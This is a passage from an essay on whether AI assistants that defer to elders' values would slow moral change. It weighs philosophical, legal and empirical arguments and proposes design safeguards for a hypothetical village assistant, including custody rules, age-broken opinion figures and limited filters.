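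*Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that cultures can change without anyone dying because people change their minds, citing gay marriage, civil rights and climate change. It also suggests that medicine may one day treat the loss of mental flexibility that some people suffer in old age. One reader adds that people with many years ahead of them have more reason to explore new ideas. Another points out that companies also grow conservative with age, which brain decline can't explain. The American panels support the post on same-sex relationships, but on most other subjects adults rarely made lasting changes to their views.

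The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that longer lives would impede progress. The economics site Econlib offers a different reply, that young people can start a competing firm if ageing chief executives refuse to give them a chance. That works in business, but a sixteen-year-old who disagrees with the valley's council cannot set up a new community to compete with it.

In *The ethics case for longevity science*, Han and de Magalhães (2026) claim that no objection to longer lives, including stagnation, is decisive. They respond to the fear of overpopulation by saying that withholding life-saving medicine would turn living people into instruments of a demographic goal. A similar argument could be made against letting people die for the sake of moral progress. But this argument offers little support for a deferential assistant, because an elder loses some influence, not her life, when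 the assistant stops treating her opinion as final. Someone can therefore welcome longer lives and still object to the assistant. Han and de Magalhães also count the ability to form and revise one's own plans as part of autonomy, and the girl would say the filter takes that ability from her.

People can also value the arrival of new generations without wanting them to think differently. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), the bioethicist Leon Kass worries about how longer lives would affect relations between generations and who holds authority, and he calls people who expect careful planning to solve such problems "woefully naive". Yet in a 1983 essay quoted in *Obsession With Radically Extending Longevity Could Hurt Society* (First Things), he describes a child as a bearer of "our hopes, our truths, and those of our tradition". A reader who agreed with him could dread a world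 with few children and still welcome an AI assistant that taught children their elders' customs.

### Values that outlast the people who held them

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list ageing and death among the reasons governments have failed to keep their values stable, since a dictator's successor may see things differently and a democracy's voters are always changing. They are unsure how much this has mattered. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

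Software does not age, and its owners can keep copies in many places. Finnveden and colleagues compare it with writing, which also preserves the views of the dead, but only in outline. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a technology they never imagined. A sufficiently advanced AI could learn a group's values in enough detail to apply them to questions that arose long after the group had died. They say such a system could preserve goals such as always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

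The nine elders' stored ratings would look dated as soon as a villager asked about something the elders had never considered, and that might prompt someone to replace the ratings. A system that could infer what the elders would have said about each new question would not look dated in this way. After the elders died, it could go on using their views to advise couples whose parents had not been born when the council met.

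Forethought is concerned with a much larger danger than one valley faces, involving AI that could do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, and values that might prevail everywhere for millions of years. It does not think stability is always bad. People may want to fix basic human rights permanently, and some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from becoming permanent. Forethought finds it plausible that an institution should resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. People in the valley would disagree about which sources to endorse. The council might accept only its own deliberations, and the girl might want a vote.

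### Being free to change one's mind

Someone who has no opinion about which way a society's values should change can still object to AI systems obstructing that change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on LessWrong, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract with the same thesis, gives three premises: values are malleable, only some changes in them are legitimate, and AI systems increasingly affect how they change.

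Legitimacy here depends on how a change comes about, especially whether the person directs it and could stop or reverse it. A girl who reads accounts by couples who married outside their community, argues with her aunt and decides after a year that she would too has changed legitimately. So has her cousin, who does all this and decides the elders were right. An assistant that used flattery to persuade either of them would be acting illegitimately, whatever they ended up believing.

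On this view, blocking the girl's inquiry wrongs her because it takes away part of her power to shape her own life. A second reason, from John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, is that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should leave themselves room to find out. A third comes from John Rawls's test of a fair society, which is whether people would choose its rules without knowing what position they would occupy. Someone who could be either the elder or the girl would probably want to keep the freedom to reconsider.

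A devout woman might answer that she never wants to lose some of her values. She would now regard losing her faith in ten years as a catastrophe, even if she gave it up freely. She can reasonably avoid books and company that might weaken it, but that does not show that her grandfather would have been entitled to make the same choice for her when she was sixteen. Every upbringing also shapes a child's values before the child can direct anything, so hardly anyone's first values would pass if self-direction were the only test. This is a harder problem for the sequence's view.

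Someone who values independent judgement can also side with elders. In *The Sociology of Disobedience*, an opinion piece on the website New Age Islam, Jaihoon (2026) complains that young people who resent a mother's advice about food will follow a fitness app without question. He writes that parents and elders are "visible, fallible, and open to debate", whereas people come to mistake an algorithm's recommendations for their own thoughts. He offers no data, and he underestimates how hard some parents are to argue with. But his point counts against an assistant that speaks for elders at least as much as against one that ignores them, because a girl using it would hear her grandmother's opinion without being able to make her grandmother defend it.

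### Whether change tends to improve values

Much of the disagreement depends on whether newer values are usually better. *Moral progress*, a review of the philosophical debate, begins with changes that few people would reverse. Two hundred years ago, slavery sustained much of the American economy, women could not vote and millions of Chinese girls had bound feet. Yet according to the review, for much of the twentieth century people saw their loss of belief in moral progress as itself a sign of moral progress. Interest in the idea revived in the 1980s and 1990s, when philosophers such as Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum looked for ways to discuss it without dogmatism.

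Such lists are limited as evidence because people judge the past by the values they hold now, so whatever changes led to those values will look like improvements. Many campaigners for alcohol prohibition no doubt expected later generations to agree with them. A believer in progress can reply that some changes came about for reasons that do not depend on hindsight. Enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, and anyone willing to listen could have understood why.

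Belief in moral progress can also be a reason to oppose faster change, because someone who thinks a society has already improved has gains to protect from the next generation. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in the book that includes the chapter *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress*, warn that people who take an inclusive morality for granted may not notice that its foundations are failing until it is too late.

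Nor does someone need to be confident in progress to think that slowing change is a loss. Let p be the chance that a new norm is better than the old one. Let h be the harm that each year of delay does if it is better, and k the harm that each year of delay prevents if it is worse. Slowing the change is then a loss on balance if:

p × h > (1 − p) × k

Suppose that wrongly keeping a father's veto over his daughter's marriage would do three times as much harm as wrongly dropping it. Delay is then a loss if the new norm has more than a one-in-four chance of being better. Two people can agree on that probability and still reach different conclusions, because one is thinking mainly of the daughters and the other of the families. The calculation also leaves out whether losses are permanent. A village that keeps the veto can drop it later, but a woman of fifty cannot recover the marriage she wanted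 at twenty. Change can also cause permanent losses, since a village may never recover a ceremony once the last person who knew it has died.

### Knowledge that nobody can state

Edmund Burke gave the classic argument for caution in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, so people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over many generations. He wrote that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself, but he wanted reformers to assume that an old institution might be useful even if nobody could explain how.

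The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how this can happen in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root eaten across the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a sensible cook who experimented would conclude that most of the work was unnecessary. Her family might then develop chronic poisoning years later, when nobody would connect it with the recipe. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa without these methods, and it still causes cyanide poisoning in some places there.

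Marriage rules could also have effects that their followers do not see. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson argue in *The Puzzle of Monogamous Marriage* (2012) that limiting each man to one wife leaves fewer men unmarried, which reduces violence and other crime. If so, a young man who called the rule pointless would be wrong, even if his grandfather could not explain its benefits.

But monogamy replaced older rules in many societies, so the example also shows that inherited rules can be worth changing. And a custom can survive for reasons other than usefulness. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), argues that Chinese parents kept binding their daughters' feet because a girl with natural feet could not marry well, so no family could safely stop alone. The practice lasted for centuries, then collapsed within about a generation in places where groups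 of parents pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. If a filter had hidden accounts of families who wanted to stop, each of those families would have kept thinking it was the only one.

The examples of cassava and footbinding suggest a rough test. A rule is most likely to contain hidden knowledge if families who broke it fared worse than families who kept it, over a long period and in conditions like today's. A rule that harms people who have no say in it, such as six-year-old girls, can persist without benefiting the community at all.

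### Change without a test

The economist Robin Hanson thinks rapid moral change has become dangerous because harmful customs are now less likely to make a culture fail. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and other recent essays, he describes cultures as evolving through selection. In the past, the world had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to starve, lose wars or join their neighbours. Now a few very large cultures share much the same values, and wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. Their norms also change faster than before. He argues that with more change and less selection, values will tend to drift towards ones that a society cannot sustain. His main example is fertility, which has fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. If the trend continues, he expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to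 become much more important.

Critics can accept Hanson's mechanism without agreeing that a culture should be judged by how likely it is to last. A culture that sends girls to university and has fewer children may be less likely to last, but that does not make it worse for the girls. A warlike culture that conquers its neighbours is adaptive in Hanson's sense, but that does not make it good. Birth rates may also recover, or fall for reasons that have little to do with values, such as the price of housing.

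An assistant that kept the valley's customs distinct would preserve some of the variety he thinks the world is losing, while a single model that gave every community the same moral advice would reduce it, even if the advice was good. But slowing change inside the valley would not restore the selection that he thinks once corrected mistakes, so if the council's marriage rule was already harmful, the assistant would keep it going.

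### Becoming a person with age

So far the case for elders has rested on what they know. Some African philosophers discuss the deeper claim that an older person may have more moral standing because she has become more fully a person. The Nigerian-born philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti presents this view in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984). On this view, a newborn is a human being but not yet a person in the full sense. One becomes a person gradually, by taking part in the community and carrying out its duties, and one can fail. Menkiti cites the Igbo proverb that what an old man sees sitting down, a young man cannot see standing up. He also observes that mourning for a small child is brief, while the funeral of an old person is elaborate.

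Someone who held Menkiti's view of personhood might find nothing wrong with giving elders' opinions more weight. For them, counting a sixteen-year-old's opinion about marriage equally with her grandmother's would be like counting an apprentice's opinion equally with a master builder's on whether a roof will hold. Menkiti wasn't writing about how to survey opinion, but he did think that the traditions he described put duties to the community before individual rights.

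The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied in *Person and Community in African Thought* (1992) that this view gives age and community too large a role. Everyone knows old people who behave badly, so growing old does not make someone morally mature. For Gyekye, a young person is already a person, with a capacity for moral judgement that the community develops but does not create. She can use it to examine the community's customs and reject some of them. He called his position moderate communitarianism because he still thought people owe a great deal to the communities that raise them.

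Menkiti's defenders can answer that he made age necessary but not sufficient for full personhood. Bernard Matolino argues in *Radicals versus Moderates* (2009) that the two philosophers are closer than Gyekye supposed, because Gyekye also often lets the community's claims prevail over individual rights. The two still differ over the girl in the valley. She is entitled to criticise the marriage rule now on Gyekye's account, but on Menkiti's she may have to earn the standing to do so.

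Another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwasi Wiredu, wrote in *Philosophy and an African Culture* (1980) that traditional Akan society, in which he had grown up, expected unquestioning obedience to superiors, who were often elders, and put little value on curiosity in the young. He considered this authoritarian and wanted it to change. But he also admired how Akan elders governed. In *Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics* (1995), he described councils that talked until they reached a decision everyone could accept. The philosopher Emmanuel Eze questioned whether such councils had relied on persuasion, since people also believed that the chief's authority was sacred.

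Wiredu could consistently value discussion among elders and dislike the obedience expected of children, because an elder in council had to give reasons that satisfied other elders, while a child had only to obey. An assistant trained to repeat the council's conclusions would pass on that obedience without the discussion.

Not all elders defended custom. The Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka interviewed older people reputed to be wise and published the results in *Sage Philosophy* (1990). He distinguished "folk sages", who explained their community's beliefs well, from "philosophic sages", who also judged those beliefs and sometimes rejected them. A developer who wanted a clear statement of custom would probably choose folk sages, and so leave out the elders most likely to support change.

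### Who may speak for a community

Communities that outsiders have long overruled can also argue that decisions about their customs belong to them, whether or not those customs are wise. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises a right to self-determination and to maintain distinctive customs and institutions, including schools. A developer in California who decided that the valley's marriage rule was backward and built an assistant to undermine it would be doing what missionaries and officials had done before, and this would be objectionable even if the rule was bad.

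But colonial governments also used hand-picked elders for their own purposes, so rule through elders is not always self-rule. The Declaration requires customs to meet international human rights standards and guarantees its rights equally to women and men. It calls on governments to pay particular attention to the needs of both elders and young people, but does not specify what to do when those needs conflict.

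In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes a group's claims to protection from outsiders, such as a majority that would buy up its land, from its claims to power to restrict its own members. He supports many claims of the first kind and rejects most of the second. A community that wants an assistant in its own language, under its own control, is asking for protection. If it also wants the assistant to keep accounts of mixed marriages from its teenagers, it is asking for a restriction. When a self-governing people imposes a restriction he rejects, Kymlicka generally prefers that outsiders support reformers inside the community. He does not think that rejecting a restriction automatically entitles outsiders to abolish it.

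The United States Supreme Court faced this problem in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). The Pueblo, a self-governing Native American community in New Mexico, admitted as members the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, had married a Navajo man and raised their children in the Pueblo. The court held that Congress had not allowed her to challenge the rule in federal court, and stressed the importance of tribal self-government. Defenders of the judgment say that a people must control its own membership to govern itself, while critics reply that Martinez was also part of that people.

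The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin pressed this objection in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that group rights often strengthen the men who already control a culture, and that much of this control takes place at home, where outsiders do not see it. She thought consulting women in general was not enough, because older women often help enforce the rules that disadvantage younger ones, so negotiations over group rights should include young women. By her standard, the girls of the valley would need to be consulted themselves, even if a council of grandmothers had already been.

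In a reply published with Okin's essay, the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri accused her of judging other women's religions from outside and on the basis of stereotypes. Al-Hibri argued that many Muslim women find grounds for equality in Islam's own sources and want to reform their communities without leaving their faith or being rescued from it. Her argument is strong against outsiders who would replace a community's authorities, but it gives less support to the authorities themselves, because the reformers she had in mind also need to read, argue and find one another, and a filter could prevent that.

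### What the young are owed, and whether they can leave

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults can destroy many of a child's future rights before she is old enough to use them. He compared such rights to property held in trust. A ten-year-old has no use for the freedom to choose a career, but parents who never let her learn to read have already taken most of it away. Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. He thought education should help a child choose whichever way of life suited her as an adult, without steering her towards or away from her parents' way.

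The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that nobody can keep every future open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up other things she might have done well. A child whose parents offer her a little of every religion may never learn what belonging to one is like. Mills's objection counts against the most ambitious reading of Feinberg, that parents should keep as many options open as possible. It does not justify the valley's filter, because the girl in the valley has already belonged to one community for sixteen years and is asking only to read about people who chose differently.

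Defenders of group autonomy often rely on the freedom to leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a group's authority depends on its members' acceptance, which they show by staying. As long as they are free to go, outsiders should not force the group to adopt their idea of a good life. He warns that a government strong enough to reform every community may be more dangerous than the communities themselves. He accepts that this means tolerating some groups that treat their members badly, and that people may lose a great deal by leaving.

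Okin answered views of this kind in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry earlier and grow up believing that a good woman would not leave. The freedom to leave means little to a nineteen-year-old mother of two with no money of her own. She may also love her family and her religion, and want the rule changed so that she can stay.

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed dividing authority over a dispute so that women would not have to choose between their culture and their rights. In a divorce, for example, a religious court might decide whether the marriage had ended while the state decided how to divide the property. If one authority failed a member, she could take that part of the matter to the other, so each would have a reason to treat her fairly. The scheme respects group authority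 more than Okin's approach does. But a woman's village may see her as a traitor if she turns to the state, and Shachar recognised that groups under outside pressure sometimes become stricter.

William Galston argues in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that a free society should protect ways of life that do not prize independent thought, but he also says that a meaningful right to leave requires that members know alternatives exist, can assess them, are free from brainwashing and have the skills to live elsewhere. The council could meet most of these conditions by sending the girl to a good school and letting her visit her cousins in the city. But if the assistant is her main source of information about the outside world, hiding how other couples live would violate the first condition, and her decision to stay at eighteen would be little evidence of whether she accepts the council's authority.

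## How an AI could respect elders without slowing change

One assistant could give both the valley's council and the sixteen-year-old girl much of what they want. The council wants the valley's language, songs and history to reach young people through a source it controls. The girl wants to read about couples who married outsiders. Developers could build such an assistant in several ways, though most of the evidence on how well these methods would work is indirect.

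No design is likely to leave the pace of change exactly as it was. In the numerical example, even an assistant that mirrors all adults equally slows change from ten points a decade to 5.3. A developer can reduce the loss by giving young people's views more weight in the assistant's position, or by making that position less influential. Lowering its influence, λ, from 0.2 to 0.05 allows change of 7.8 points a decade even if the assistant mirrors only the two oldest cohorts.

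### Custody of knowledge without authority over opinions

The council can control knowledge that belongs to the valley without deciding what members ought to value. For each song, story or family tree in the assistant's collection, the developer records a custodian and a rule about who may see it. The assistant follows those rules but refuses any instruction to give a single approved opinion. This limits weighting and restricts filtering to the collection.

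Mukurtu, archive software that grew out of work with the Warumungu people of central Australia, already lets a community decide who can see each item, for example by family or gender. This is good evidence that item-by-item rules are practical, but not that they have no effect on young people's values.

The weakness is that a council can stretch the idea of custody to cover a subject such as contraception. To check for this, a developer could ask whether the material came from the community and whether the custodian would also withhold it from someone who agreed with the council. Facts about contraception fail both tests. A sacred song can pass both even if it contains a marriage rule, and the assistant could still explain in ordinary words that the rule exists and that people disagree about it. A memoir by a woman who left the valley is harder to judge, because she may describe a ceremony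 that isn't hers to share as part of her own life story. The assistant could offer her story without the ceremony and mention the omission.

### Reporting disagreement by age

The assistant could report how opinion differs between age groups, to avoid presenting the elders' view as everybody's. Suppose approval in the valley of marrying outsiders falls with age as in the numerical example, from 70 per cent among people in their twenties to 20 per cent among people in their seventies. The assistant would give those figures, the average of 45 per cent, and the council's position.

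*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an official view can leave out a lot. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose questions they considered realistic, important and distinctive of their culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values and wrote an answer, once from their community's point of view and once from their own.

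One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background. Speaking for the community, this participant ranked modesty first, but in their personal ranking they put rewarding competence first and did not include modesty.

Across the sample, people's own values resembled but did not match what they thought their community valued. Yao and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a community may lag behind its members' priorities because shared perceptions take time to form, though the researchers did not follow anyone over time. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, demographic groups within a culture differed by about 0.31 points on average, nearly as much as the 0.35 between cultures.

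A developer could not get the same information by asking a language model to imitate the community. The models the researchers tested came closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older adults.

Accurate figures about what others believe can change what people do. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. If the girl's friends also keep quiet because they think they are alone, such figures could influence them more than any argument.

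Such figures are hard to collect in a small community. If 100 of the valley's few hundred people in their twenties answer, the margin of error is about eight points, and figures for smaller groups could reveal who said what. People may also give the answer their family expects. Publishing results by age could pressure a young man who agrees with his grandfather, since he would learn that most of his friends do not.

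### A starting guess that the user can overrule

An assistant could treat the community's values as a first guess about a user, and drop the guess when she expresses different values. Yao and colleagues recommend this in an appendix, where they describe community information as a "revisable prior" that helps when a system knows little about someone. They did not build or test such a system.

The design reduces weighting, but only if the user's statement really does override the guess. A common way to combine a prior with new evidence is a weighted average:

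estimate = (k × community average + n × user's average) ÷ (k + n)

Here n is the number of times the user has expressed a view, and k is how many such statements the community average counts as. Suppose people in the valley rate the importance of family approval in marriage at 80 out of 100, the girl once rates it at about 20, and k is 10. The estimate falls only to about 75, so the assistant would keep advising her as if she largely agreed with her neighbours. To let her overrule the estimate, the assistant would have to use 20 on this subject and keep the community average only for subjects she has not mentioned.

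A general profile of someone's values is not very informative, even as a first guess. Re³Culture used participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants put more emphasis on conformity than on self-direction when the subject was law and social justice, but three times as much on self-direction when it was personal life choices. A developer who wants a starting guess about people's values in marriage therefore needs to ask them about marriage specifically.

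The dataset contains little information about elders. Its participants were ordinary members of four national cultures who were already somewhat familiar with language models, so it probably missed many of the old people a village would consult.

An assistant that builds on what users have said can also hold them to it, as the personal assistants did in Tomašev and colleagues' model. The valley's assistant could reduce this risk by letting old statements expire and asking users again. Asking again would do little for a girl who has heard only one opinion about marriage, because she would repeat that opinion.

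### Consulting again, with seats for the young

Elders' ratings stay current only if someone keeps collecting them. The valley's contract with its developer could make each consultation expire after, say, five years. After that, the assistant would stop presenting a community position until a new panel had met. This would keep the record from becoming fixed and prevent the kind of gap that opened between South Africa's written and living customary law. It would also give the council a reason to take part.

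The panel's membership affects the pace of change more than how often it meets. With a λ of 0.2, a panel of the two oldest cohorts gives a long-run pace of 4.2 points a decade even with constant updating. A panel drawn equally from all six cohorts gives 5.0 even if it meets once every twenty years. If people in their twenties held half the seats and the two oldest cohorts held the rest, the pace would be 5.5 with constant updating.

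Giving young people a seat does not guarantee that they will speak independently. The council might nominate an obedient nephew, and a young woman might not contradict her grandmother in person. The developer could choose young members by lot and collect everyone's answers privately before any discussion.

The panel also needs the right task, because people have many reasons for preferring one answer to another. Yao and colleagues examined users' explanations of their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an existing collection. Agreement with the user's values was mentioned in 11.4 per cent of the explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7 per cent. An elder who chooses an answer about marriage because it is clearer could therefore teach the model a view she does not hold.

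Asking panel members to rank their reasons would give a clearer signal. In Re³Culture, an AI judge rated 95.3 per cent of written answers as consistent with the values their writers had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5 per cent, which suggests that the order carries some information.

### Extra weight for the young

A community could also give young people's votes more weight. MacAskill (2019), in *Age-Weighted Voting*, suggested this for national elections, hoping it would lead politicians to take a longer view. Votes from people aged 18 to 27 would have a weight of six, falling by one every ten years to a weight of one for people aged 68 or over. The effective median age of American voters would fall from 55 to 40, so the young would not dominate. He found the idea interesting but wanted far more investigation before endorsing it. *Age-Weighted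 Voting?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists some of his open questions, including whether younger people do think more about the future.

His six age groups nearly match the six cohorts in the numerical example. Applying his weights there reduces L from 2.5 to 1.67 and raises the long-run pace from 5.3 points a decade to 6.0. But weighted approval is 53 per cent, while only 45 per cent of adults approve. If the assistant reported the weighted figure as the community's view, it would present a minority view as the majority's. Weighted votes could decide the assistant's rules, but the assistant should still report opinion with everyone counted equally.

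Many people would object that equal citizens should have equal votes. MacAskill answers that everyone would have the same voting weight over a lifetime. That would not be true of a woman who is 70 when the system begins, because she never had the extra weight given to young voters. *Too old to vote?* adds that nobody has a reliable way to decide how large the weights should be, and argues that equal influence might, in some realistic circumstances, require giving older citizens more weight.

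*Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* defends weighting votes by age for anyone who believes that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or in decisions that bind them. It argues that anyone who accepts either principle has reason to accept a version that gives some people more say than others. Gosseries (2022), in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, considers two arguments for favouring younger voters, one from future residence and one from differences in lifetime, and finds neither conclusive.

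The case for giving young people's views extra weight is stronger for marriage rules than for most elections. A woman of twenty may live under the valley's rule for sixty years, while a widow of eighty will probably never marry again. The widow could reply that whether anyone still speaks her language after she dies depends on whom her grandchildren marry.

Youth quotas avoid some of this dispute because they reserve seats but leave each member with one vote. Uganda reserves five seats in its parliament for representatives of young people, though five members cannot decide much alone. Raising young people's participation would also keep votes equal. *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*, from the University of Bath, discusses the legal scholar Samuel Moyn's proposal for proxy and weighted voting in the United States. It argues that politicians attend to the elderly because older people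 vote at higher rates than the young. In the valley, paying young people for time spent rating practice answers might achieve much of what extra votes would.

### Filters limited to danger

The developer could let the council withhold dangerous material, but not viewpoints, from minors. The assistant would tell users when it was withholding something and why, let them appeal, and lift the limits at 18, as the parental controls on ChatGPT already do. If young people regained half the lost ground after the filter ended, the long-run pace in the numerical example would be 7.5 points a decade instead of five.

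The European Union's Digital Services Act is one legal model for disclosure and appeal. It requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post and to hear complaints about the removal. An assistant that declines to mention something is harder to police, because there is no removed post for anyone to notice.

Disclosing the filter may not do much on its own, since newsletters about blocked news sites did not get the Beijing students to visit them. But it might lead some users to look for what the assistant left out, just as China's block on Instagram led some users to look for what was blocked. A council that wanted its filter to work would therefore have a reason to keep the filter secret, so the developer would need to insist on disclosure from the start.

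The council might also stretch "danger" to cover accounts of marrying out, on the grounds that families sometimes attack couples who do it. The threat may be real, but it comes from the relatives, and hiding the accounts would leave the girl less prepared for it. The assistant could give her the accounts along with advice on staying safe.

If appeals went to the council, the girl would have to tell its members what she wanted to read. An outside reviewer could judge the request without learning her name.

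### What three users would hear

Suppose three people use the valley's assistant. The girl asks for accounts by couples who married out, the health worker asks what people in the valley think about marrying out, and a council member asks whether the assistant will uphold the valley's rule. The table shows each design applied separately to these requests.

| Design | What the girl is told | What the health worker is told | What the council member is told |
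|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of knowledge only | Several accounts. A wedding song in one of them belongs to a family, which she can ask about it. | The council opposes marrying out, but its position does not settle what members should value. | The assistant will protect songs and family records, but will not present the rule as beyond dispute. |
| Disagreement by age | The accounts, and that 70 per cent of people in their twenties approve, compared with 20 per cent in their seventies. | The same figures, the average of 45 per cent, and the council's position. | The same figures, with an offer to publish the council's reasons beside them. |
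| Starting guess | Advice that assumes she wants her family's approval, until she says she would choose for herself. | Couples differ, so she should ask each one what matters to them. | Advice that fits his own support for the rule, with no promise to apply it to others. |
| Repeated consultation | Whatever the latest panel has agreed to release, with the panel's date and its members' ages. | The arguments on both sides of the panel, and when the next one meets. | The rule is open to discussion at the next panel, where young people will also have seats. |
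| Extra weight for the young | The accounts, if the weighted vote allows them. | How the panel voted and with what weights, and separately that 45 per cent of adults approve. | The result, and how much each age group's votes counted. |
| Filters limited to danger | The accounts, except for a passage describing a method of self-harm, with the reason and a way to appeal. | A public list of what the assistant withholds from minors. | The assistant cannot hide the accounts, but he can add a reply to them. |

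Some of these designs protect the girl only when combined with others. A panel with young members could still vote to hide the accounts, and the starting guess helps her only after she has disagreed with it. Limits on filtering secure her access to the accounts but do not correct the health worker's picture of the valley. A developer would therefore need at least one safeguard against filtering and another against weighting. Custody rules, figures broken down by age and limits on filters are easy to combine, and none of them requires unequal votes.

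### Teaching a model to follow or predict moral change

All six designs tie the assistant to the views of people alive today. A more ambitious idea is to have a model learn how values change and adjust accordingly. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this idea built from nine centuries of writing.

The researchers took 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of the Llama 3 language model, one small and one large, on each century's writing. These models stood in for the people of their time. The researchers put thousands of moral questions to them and condensed the answers into 19 numbers that described each century's values. They then set an AI three tasks:

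- **Follow.** The AI receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match that century's values.
- **Predict.** It receives the same information, but scores more for resembling later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The AI's answers also help to train the models that stand in for people, so each side influences the other. The score depends on how closely those simulated people come to resemble later centuries.

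The simplest method retrained the AI on the latest century's preferences. Two others extended past trends. One used a straight line, so if an attitude rose from 40 to 50 between one century and the next, its target would be 60. The other fitted a curve and looked two centuries ahead. The table gives the scores when the AI learned through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Higher scores are better, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.

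| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the latest century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Keeping up beat both forecasts on the Predict task, which was meant to reward forecasting. This gives some support to repeated consultation. However, with another training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the curve did best on both Follow and Predict. Some of those runs damaged the AI so badly that the researchers could not score it. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

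The researchers also acknowledge that their texts lack cultural diversity and that their models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. A deeper problem is that two of the tasks reward an AI for moving towards whatever came later, although the researchers say they make no assumption about which direction is progress. If a later century had brought back slavery, the scoring would have counted that as progress too.

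### When the forecast is wrong

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested forecasting over a much shorter period. He gave GPT-4o past General Social Survey figures for the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, including 11 per cent in 1973, 42 per cent in 2010 and 62 per cent in 2021. He then asked it to predict the 2024 figure. The model's training data ended in October 2023 and the interviews began the following April, so the data could not have included the result. The model predicted 69 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance of a figure between 66 and 72, but the survey found 55 per cent.

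Acceptance fell in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 29, it dropped from 79 to 69 per cent, although they remained the most accepting group. Part of the fall may not be real, because the survey had moved towards online interviews, in which people may answer sensitive questions more frankly. The fall may also be temporary, because 2024 was a bitter election year. Ghenis thinks the long rise will probably continue.

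Models do pick up some slow trends. Ghenis also had an older model predict the 2024 answers to 16 questions from the 2010 figures. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. But that model's training ran until 2021, so it may have included many of the surveys in between. Daryani and colleagues also found that models usually missed reversals, even when describing the past.

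Ghenis argues that short-term falls matter little if the aim is to learn what people would value with more wealth, better information and time to reflect. As a clue, he cites acceptance in 2024 of 67 per cent among the richest quarter of Americans and 43 per cent among the poorest. He accepts that this gap does not prove that wealth changes values. Using the gap as a guide would also give the rich extra weight in what the AI treats as everyone's future opinion.

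Even with better forecasts, an assistant that runs ahead of the young would also pull them in a particular direction. Suppose the valley's assistant stays two steps ahead of people in their twenties, at 90 per cent approval of marrying outsiders. The next cohort has second thoughts and, without the assistant's influence, would enter at 60 per cent, ten points below the cohort before it. With a λ of 0.2, it enters at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 per cent, so the assistant has cancelled six points of the ten-point drop.

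They could complain, like a girl whose assistant speaks only for elders, that someone else has already decided where their generation should end up. Ghenis himself would forbid developers to use forecasts to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate. A developer could still show the valley's panel a forecast, with its margin of error, and let the members debate whether they want it to come true.
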